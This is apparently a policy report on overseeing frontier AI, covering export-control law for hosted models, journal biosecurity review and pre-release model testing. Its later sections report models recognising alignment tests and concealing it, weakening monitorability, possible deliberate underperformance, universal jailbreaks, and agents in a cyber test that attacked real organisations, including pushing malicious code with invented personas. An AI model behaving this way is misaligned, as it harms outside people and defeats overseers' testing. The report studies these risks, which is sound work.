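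He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that fear some factual basis. But the fear does not obviously justify a ban on customers in Canada. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agent could use the service through a Canadian account. That is a fair concern about anonymous customers, but a weak reason to exclude a British engineer whom Anthropic employs and sees every day.

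### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, Commerce also had to treat using it over the internet as an export or a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control, and the law fits them to very different degrees.

| What the government controls | Whom it reaches | Legal fit |
|---|---|---|
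| The model's parameters | Mainly the developer's foreign staff, since the parameters never leave its servers | Good, because the parameters are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguable, if an answer is information needed for a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

The June letter targeted the last of these. BIS had addressed a similar question in three published opinions on cloud computing, where customers use remote machines or software over the internet. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customers make with it. In 2011 it concluded that such a company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014 it advised that letting people run a program online, without downloading it,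 is not an export of the software.

The 2014 opinion covers the situation most like Fable's, since customers also use Fable online without downloading it. The three opinions are still on the BIS website, according to Mayer Brown, and companies have built businesses on them. Latham & Watkins cautions, however, that each opinion addressed a specific set of facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. BIS could argue that an AI model that writes attack software is unlike anything it had in mind in 2014.

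Commerce has two better arguments than simply claiming that access is a release. The first concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can rebuild a model's abilities this way, as Anthropic has often warned they do, then access gives them more than individual replies. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, recover source code from it, so the possibility of laborious extraction has never been enough to trigger the rule. That comparison works for an ordinary customer, but less well for a laboratory running thousands of accounts to distill a model.

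The other argument is that a reply containing working attack code might itself be technology, which the developer plainly releases to whoever asked for it. That theory would support controls on particular kinds of answer, which is roughly what Fable's safeguards were for. It wouldn't support a ban on asking the model to fix a spreadsheet, unless the safeguards were so weak that only a ban would work. The dispute was over whether they were that weak. In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, a customer argues that the order went beyond the statute.

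Many members of Congress had assumed that Commerce lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under the law as written "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A Senate companion was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

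A bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes pass one just to remove doubt. This one was also aimed at Chinese companies renting American chips far more than at people chatting with a model. It would still give BIS most of the authority assumed in the June letter. One supporter said in the debate that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text refers to "a foreign person" without naming any country, so a later Secretary could use it as broadly as Lutnick used the current law.

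### Nationality as a filter

There are real reasons to consider nationality. Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad through family members at home. A visiting engineer may also return home and take a job with a military supplier. These reasons are strongest for a few countries and for knowledge that a person can take away and build on.

They are weak for a hosted model that anyone might misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 million users, 30 million of them American, and that one American in 100,000 and five foreigners in 100,000 want to use it for attacks. Nationality then predicts risk quite strongly, and a perfect ban on foreigners would stop 3,500 of the 3,800 attackers. But it would also shut out almost 70 million harmless people, about 20,000 for each attacker stopped, and leave 300 attackers with full access. That is far too many if a bypass is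 as dangerous as Sacks believed, and if it is as minor as Anthropic believed, the ban was not worth having.

A perfect ban isn't possible. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a person is but not their nationality, and people can disguise the address. A developer could ask for identity documents, as banks do, but that takes time to set up, and an American who has passed the check can still lend out the account. Much of the traffic also doesn't come from people typing into a website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points to company tools with a built-in model and to software agents that send requests by themselves. If an American firm's sales program calls Fable on behalf of a Brazilian employee in Chicago, Anthropic can see the firm's account but not the employee's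 nationality.

Within two weeks, Commerce had moved away from limiting access by nationality. Its letter of 26 June approved organisations and gave their foreign employees access along with everyone else, leaving each organisation responsible for its own staff. This is much closer to what a developer can check. Commerce also implicitly accepted the risk of giving access to a foreign employee at a vetted power company, which makes it hard to see why the same person had been an unacceptable risk on 12 June.

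The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar line in November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The nationality of the individual user doesn't matter. The rule also controls the shipment of physical chips, so BIS did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. Companies can hide their ownership behind subsidiaries, and data centres will have to investigate, but a data centre has far fewer large customers to check than Fable has users.

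The government could resolve some of what remains unclear about the June order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and whether Commerce had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Test results for Fable and its competitors on the same tasks would show whether the order removed a danger or only one of several routes to it. An act of Congress or a court ruling on the meaning of "release" would clarify the law more than another private letter would.

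Developers already hold data that could help show whether nationality works as a filter. They could identify the nationalities of as many owners of accounts closed for serious misuse as possible, then compare how many of those accounts a nationality rule would have stopped with how many a check on the customer's organisation would have stopped. Closed accounts include only people who were caught, so BIS would also need to hire testers to try to open accounts under false nationalities and count how many succeed. If most do, a nationality rule would mainly keep out people who report their nationality truthfully.

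## Can reviewers recognise danger in advance? Biosecurity review at scientific journals

Journal editors can't screen readers by nationality, because anyone can read a published paper, so they have to judge whether the contents are dangerous. The larger journals have tried to do this since 2003. They have almost never rejected a paper on security grounds, so it is hard to tell whether they judge the danger well.

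### From the 2003 statement to a flagged manuscript

The editors acted partly because they feared that Congress would act first. *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005), written by the then editor of *Nature*, lists the people who met in January 2003 to draft a joint statement. Besides editors and scientists, they included officials from the White House science office, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA. The officials wanted scientists to regulate themselves and were not yet asking for tighter restrictions.

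The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) acknowledged that no list or definition could capture the information that terrorists might use, and so left publication decisions to each editor. Where the potential harm of publishing outweighed the benefit, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". The editors agreed on no common threshold, and Campbell noted two years later that journals still had no shared framework for biosecurity concerns.

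The keyword search at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) flags any manuscript that names a microbe on the government's select agents list, which covers the most tightly regulated germs and toxins. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes on to the committee. Gordon and colleagues report that the society has published some of these papers with an accompanying editorial.

*Nature* and its sister journals relied more on advisers, at least in 2005, including scientists at American national laboratories and at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory. An editor worried about a paper had to tell a small group of senior editors, who could send it to an adviser. Campbell thought it unwise to give advisers a checklist, because nobody could anticipate the less obvious risks, so the journals just asked them whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. The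 journals told authors if such advice had affected the decision, but not who had given it. If a journal rejected the paper, it normally kept the matter confidential, so the next journal would get no warning.

The arrangement could be haphazard. In 2005 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, was about to publish a paper that modelled a terrorist attack on the milk supply. According to Campbell, an author had checked with the Department of Health and Human Services. The department had advised against publication, but the author denied getting a reply. The paper passed the journal's full review, and the department contacted the Academy only after a reporter had been in touch. The Academy delayed the paper briefly, talked to officials and then published it.

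### What the journals have counted

Few journals have published figures, and these cover different things over different periods. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, gave a National Academies committee a list of every manuscript that the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, had reviewed by then. In *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale, a consultant to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adds two rejections that an editor had described at an international meeting in 2008.

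| Reviewer | Period | Manuscripts reviewed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | To June 2005 | More than 500 involving select agents | None withheld | Campbell |
| ASM journals | To February 2023 | No count given | None rejected or redacted | Gordon and colleagues |
| Nature journals | To June 2005 | "Several" sent to advisers | No decision affected | Campbell |
| *PNAS* | To June 2005 | More than 100 mentioning the highest-risk agents | None changed or delayed before the milk paper | Campbell |
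| One unnamed journal | To 2008 | No count given | Two rejected | Nightingale |
| *Journal of Infectious Diseases* | 2013 | No count given | Authors removed genetic data from two papers | Harris |
| NSABB | 2005 to 2016 | Six | All published, some after revision | Harris |

A single journal can do little to prevent publication. One of the two rejected papers appeared elsewhere after its author refused to make the changes the editor wanted.

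The number of rejections also understates what editors do, because changes made by agreement may never be counted. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes several occasions when an editor persuaded authors to remove or alter details.

Most journals had no system that could produce a count. Harris reports that David Patrone and two colleagues surveyed 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 2011 and published the results in 2012. Only 11 said their journal had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine in ten of those without one did not plan to write one. (Harris also gives 11 as the number of editors with any experience of biosecurity review, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) Nearly three quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity threats, but none had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. About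 a third accepted that national security might require some form of censorship.

A separate survey had similar results. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly chosen journals and received replies from 155. Of those, 7.7 per cent had a written policy and 5.8 per cent had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Journals with a policy were probably more willing to answer, so the true share with one may have been lower. Some large publishers have adopted policies since then.

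### Twenty false alarms for one find

This example uses illustrative figures to estimate how well even a careful journal could do. Suppose its reviewers receive 20,000 manuscripts. For comparison, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that ASM receives about 17,500 a year. Two of the 20,000 are so dangerous that nobody should publish them in full. The reviewers catch half of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of the rest.

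| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | About 20 | About 21 |
| Passed | 1 | About 19,978 | About 19,979 |
| Total | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |

The reviewers wrongly flag only one harmless paper in a thousand, but they still raise about 20 false alarms for each dangerous paper they catch. An editor who has looked into 20 flagged papers and found nothing will be inclined to approve the next one without much scrutiny.

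Now suppose that none of the 20,000 papers is dangerous. The editors see 20 flags instead of 21 and reject nothing. They might also reject nothing in the first case, if the one dangerous paper they caught is published after its authors agree to cut a passage. Outsiders would see no difference between the two years, even though the editors missed a dangerous paper in the first and published it.

If dangerous papers were as common as in the example, ASM, which receives 17,500 manuscripts a year, would have received 17 or 18 of them in a decade and caught about nine. It reports never having rejected or redacted one. So either dangerous papers are rarer than in the example, or ASM's reviewers catch far fewer than half, or they recognised some and decided that the benefits of publishing were greater. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Scientists may not notice dangers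 readily. According to Harris, British researchers who held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work. The best-known case, the bird flu papers, shows how much experts' judgment of the benefits can change.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The NSABB received both papers in November and, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, voted unanimously that neither journal should publish its paper in full.

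The board advised the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and to add an account of the research's purpose and safety measures. More than 20 members wrote in both journals that the "significant potential for harm" exceeded the benefits of publication, according to The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*. At first they worried mainly about deliberate misuse, and less about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work.

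The advice soon proved hard to carry out. No one was in place to decide who should see the missing details. Harris describes a second, legal problem. Once a journal held back part of a paper, that part might lose the fundamental research exclusion, and the authors might then need an export licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague. The NSABB and the World Health Organization also worried about a 2011 agreement, which had taken years to negotiate, to share samples of dangerous flu viruses between countries. Governments that supplied samples might stop if others kept the results from them.

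The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, though it still wanted changes to the text. The majority reasoned that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely.

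In about four months, the board went from unanimously opposing Kawaoka's paper to unanimously supporting it. This was partly because the authors had made the papers clearer and members had learned more about the benefits, but the experiments were the same. If a panel of specialists with months to study two papers can change its mind this much, an editor with a few weeks and one outside adviser will often misjudge the danger. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, but that doesn't show that the first verdict was mistaken, because most small risks never lead to harm.

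Fouchier's paper also needed permission from a government. The Dutch authorities decided that sending the revised manuscript to an American journal was an export under European rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier objected that basic research was exempt, but applied for a licence and received it in April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement the next year. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether a scientific manuscript needs a licence. Kawaoka, whose work was fundamental research under American law, needed no licence to publish very similar findings.

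### Two papers that got through more easily

In September 2005 the NSABB reviewed two papers on the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, one of which described a reconstruction of it. The board recommended publication and asked the authors to say more about the benefits for public health. *Science* and *Nature* published them with an editorial. The virus had already killed tens of millions of people, so the recommendation contrasts sharply with the board's first verdict on H5N1. A defender of both decisions could answer that people today have some immunity to strains related to the 1918 virus, and that existing drugs would help. If so, the board was judging how well the world could cope with an outbreak, which is much harder than judging whether a paper describes something dangerous.

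The horsepox paper of 2018 never came under the US oversight policies for federally funded research. A Canadian university team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, with money from an American drug company that wanted a better vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, disputed both the scientific and the commercial case for the project. The dual-use committee at *PLOS ONE* reviewed the paper before the journal published it, but the committee's view of the main finding hardly mattered by then, because news of the team's success had been public since the previous summer.

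*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* adds to these cases a paper on H7N1, another bird flu strain. Reviewers cleared all of them for publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have nearly always published this kind of research in full, usually after asking for more information about safety and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value.

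### Why review moved to the funding stage

Journal editors usually see research only after the work is done. By then the laboratory has the virus, and the team may have described its results in emails, at conferences or in a preprint, a version of the paper posted online before a journal accepts it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68 per cent of preprint servers did some kind of screening before posting, though its scope varied. Journal review also comes too late to prevent a laboratory accident during the research. Many scientists and security experts objected to the H5N1 work simply because they thought it was unsafe, according to a study of the dispute by Gigi Gronvall, which the National Academies quote.

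Nightingale reports that editors at the 2008 meeting were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for research to be reviewed from the first proposal onwards. ASM has likewise argued that risky research needs extra review well before publication. British funders began checking grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, although *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little was said publicly about how anyone carried out such assessments.

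The United States moved gradually in the same direction. On 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting on the revised papers, the government issued a policy that required funding agencies to review work on 15 agents. *Biosecurity Policy in the US* (Lev and Samimian-Darash, 2014) traces the policy to the H5N1 controversy. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and from September 2015 universities also had to review work on the 15 agents.

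A 2017 framework replaced the pause. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services would review a project before funding it if the work was likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. By 2022 the department's reviewers had considered only three projects. Like the number of journal rejections, this figure is ambiguous. Very little research may have met the definition, or the funding agency, which chose which projects to refer, may have referred too few.

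In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a single policy to cover both kinds of review, with a wider list of agents and stricter scrutiny for potential pandemic pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. NIH told grant holders that it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight and suspend support for the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

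The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent panel must conclude that it does not before an agency can fund it. The panel should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases.

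The policy is unusually explicit that reviewers are making forecasts. Research "has the potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", and a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This is more guidance than the 2003 statement gave editors, but one biologist may consider a 1 per cent chance non-trivial while another sets the threshold at 20 per cent. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. ASM objects that the categories are too broad and would hold back work on infectious diseases, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University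 of Minnesota.

The policy's most useful provision for measuring detection is an audit. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition, and each year the panel may recheck up to a quarter of the "no" answers. If 8,000 researchers answered no and a random check of 2,000 found five mistakes, the panel could estimate about 20 mistakes in all. None of the journal counts includes such a check on the papers that editors let through. The policy allows the audit but doesn't require it, so the government, like the journals, could end up not knowing how many cases it missed.

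Private research still falls largely outside the policy. Universities that take federal money must report risky privately funded projects once a year, and the government "strongly" encourages other laboratories to set up equivalent oversight. A company-funded Canadian team, like the one that made horsepox, could still go ahead. Journals remain the last check on such work, and the policy says only that editors "could consider" stricter review.

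The new system was not fully running by late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The 2025 suspension lasts until the agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the affected projects as paused.

### Publishing a finding but not all the data

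The July policy does not ban purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will instead bring agencies together to monitor work that combines AI with biology. The policy leaves a gap between designing an agent on a computer and proposing to make it, where researchers had already found a weakness.

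Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team told the software's makers and worked with them for months on repairs. The repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so they did not test whether the designs were really dangerous.

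The team then had to decide how to share its data safely, a problem no one had solved in 2012. Other scientists could use the full data to check the result, but someone could also use it to look for a way past the software. The team published the paper and placed the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking for the data, where they work and why they want it. It applies stricter conditions to the more hazardous material. *Science* accepted the arrangement.

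In March 2012 the NSABB urged the government to set up controlled access to sensitive findings "expeditiously". The first prominent example came 13 years later, from a company, a journal and a private organisation. Controlled access works best when the public can learn the main lesson without the data, as in this case, where DNA companies needed to know that their software had a weakness and how to fix it. It would have been less help with the H5N1 papers, because the sensitive data were the mutations that health officials wanted to look for. Once an approved scientist has a copy, the organisation can't take it back. For AI, the practical lesson is that outsiders can run a published procedure for deciding who gets access, which the trusted-partner scheme still lacks.

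### The same problem at the end of a training run

A government that asks for an AI model as close as possible to its launch version is in much the same position as a journal editor, because both review work that has already been done. By then the developer has spent the money to train the model, employees may already be using it, and a thief could copy its parameters. A reviewer who finds something alarming then has to ask the company to delay a product it has already built, with competitors close behind.

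Earlier review would be harder to arrange for AI than for biology. NIH can refuse to pay for an experiment, but AI developers mostly pay for their own training runs. Predicting the results may also be harder. A virologist who applies for a grant has to explain what the experiment is meant to produce. A developer about to train a general model knows roughly how large it will be, but not all the skills it will have, so officials reviewing the plan would have little to examine. Testing at several points during development would be a reasonable compromise, as SecureBio's early start on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

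Journals could test directly whether experts can recognise danger in a scientific paper. Biosecurity specialists could write mock manuscripts that look dangerous but describe methods that would not work, so that a leak would do no harm. With the editors' agreement, they could mix these with ordinary submissions and send the same set to several panels that did not know about each other. They could then count how many planted papers each panel missed, how many harmless ones it flagged and how often the panels agreed. Journals could also recheck papers they have already passed. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints for dual-use content in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, so this is now practical on a large scale. ASM's two decades without a rejection would be fairly good evidence that dangerous papers are rare if the panels caught most of the planted papers,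 but very weak evidence if they missed most of them.

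## Does testing a model before release find what matters?

Danger is easier to recognise in an AI model than in a virology paper, because testers can ask the model to do something dangerous and watch what happens, whereas a journal editor has to imagine what somebody could do with a manuscript. Testers have found real weaknesses, but they can measure what a model is able to do much better than they can predict how it will behave after release. In July 2026, models also attacked outside organisations during the tests.

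### How the tests work

A capability test measures the most a model can do. AISI tests cyber skills on "ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) has a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. As a trusted tester, AISI can switch off the developer's filters. It needs to do this because if a model refuses to attack the network, AISI can't tell whether it is able to.

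Test results also depend on time and computing power. Testers usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A test with too little time or computing can therefore make a model look weaker than it would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker. Tests also go out of date. After testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring, AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer reveal differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time response. Classified knowledge is most useful for designing these harder tests, since the NSA knows more than most outsiders about how skilled attackers get past real defences.

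Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the released version to do what the unfiltered one can. Testers need the finished filters for this, and ideally help from the engineers who built them. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so a minor jailbreak may give access only to something blocked out of caution. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious.

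A reviewer who insists on a model with no jailbreaks will probably never approve one. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully resistant, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that generated universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Reviewers therefore have to judge how severe each jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others could find them. Officials had no agreed scale like this when they read Amazon's report on Fable in June.

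Neither kind of test means much without a comparison. Testers may give the same tasks to earlier models and to competitors' models. In Amazon's report, Fable wrote code that exploited one software flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Testers may also compare people who have the new model with people who don't, to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people get from AI. NIST's draft guide, which is out for comment, is about this second comparison.

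### What the tests have found

AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before their release in late 2024. AISI has published far more than CAISI since then, mostly on cyber attacks. By AISI's account, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the spring of 2026, was the second model to finish one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. (A supply-chain attack slips harmful code into software that other people build on.)

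AISI's cyber tests help estimate how long a head start for defenders lasts. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on these tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI used its own tasks, not the NSA's benchmark, so the lag for covered frontier models could differ. If it is similar, a utility that gets a covered model early has roughly half a year to repair its systems, and that time is shrinking. AISI and CAISI also found in a joint evaluation that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills.

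The best evidence that early access helps is a weakness that testers find and the developer fixes before release. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an example with clear dates, but SecureBio is a private tester. For the government institutes, the fullest accounts come from the developers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could exploit about half the time, and that it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version. Anthropic reported the same month that it had given both institutes prototypes of its classifiers before deploying them, and that it redesigned its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

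Government testers can evidently find weaknesses that a developer's own staff miss. It is harder to tell how often, because both companies had good reason to praise their testers and a list of successes doesn't include the weaknesses that everyone overlooked.

Outside testers can also start well before a launch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an early version of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was unsure. It based this partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, and the company could edit the published summary. A government agency could start just as early without letting the developer edit its summary.

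### Had a government body tested Fable 5?

Fable's case could show whether pre-release testing would have prevented the June shutdown, but neither CAISI nor Anthropic appears to have said when CAISI tested the original safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The improved safeguards did not exist until after the government's order of 12 June, but CAISI could have tested the originals at any time from before the launch on 9 June to the end of the month.

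Fable 5 may well have been tested before launch. Anthropic's 2024 agreement provided for such testing, and the company mentions nearly two years of this work with the government. But the commitments that accompanied Fable's return included "expanded" early access to models and their safeguards, which suggests that the earlier access was narrower. AISI's list of its publications includes an evaluation of Mythos Preview but none of Fable 5.

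If CAISI did test the safeguards before launch, it either missed the method that Amazon's researchers found or saw something like it and thought it minor. Its later verdict fits the second possibility. The failure in June would then have been poor communication inside the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and sent the letter to Anthropic. If CAISI did not test them, officials had to judge Amazon's report in a day with no results of their own to compare it with. Either way, with a ready set of scores for older models, officials could have checked within hours whether Fable was doing anything new, instead of learning it from Anthropic two weeks later.

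### When a model suspects a test

Some tests measure how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users or ignores limits they have set. These are called alignment evaluations, and they lose much of their value if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. (AISI had evidently regained early access to Anthropic's models, having gone without Mythos 5.1.)

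The 96 per cent would be easier to interpret next to the same measurement for ordinary work. A model that classifies almost everything as a likely test, including real work for an accountant, can't use that classification to behave differently in tests, but it could if it classified 96 per cent of evaluations and only 5 per cent of real tasks that way.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company found signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The post argues that Anthropic barely estimated whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous than it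 is. Earlier experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test.

It is also becoming harder to tell from a model's writing whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's pre-release tests and found that many of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving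 model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers now need access to a model's internal workings to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested and see how the model behaves when they suppress that awareness. Under the June order, the government asks developers for access to a model, but the order doesn't specify how deep that access goes. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) also propose using game theory to design tests that account for a model reasoning strategically about its situation. Capability tests are less exposed to the problem, but a model could still do badly on them on purpose.

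Developers have the deepest access, and they may not be able to settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report.

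METR had much more information for its review of another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So a developer and a well-informed reviewer could disagree, months later, about whether a model had passed a written threshold. The NSA's director will have to decide similar borderline cases before release.

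### Attacks during testing

In late July 2026, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

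AISI blames its own set-up for part of this. Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had already had a smaller warning. Its study of cheating, published on 21 July, described a model that faced another accidentally impossible challenge and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

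The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents given correct instructions did the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other developers.

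AISI learned this late and by accident. Anthropic's partners had first received Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than six weeks earlier. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because the government wanted time to evaluate it. Nobody appears to have reported this behaviour in either model before its release. AISI used the models in a configuration that ordinary customers can't get, so a pre-release test with the filters on might well have missed the behaviour.

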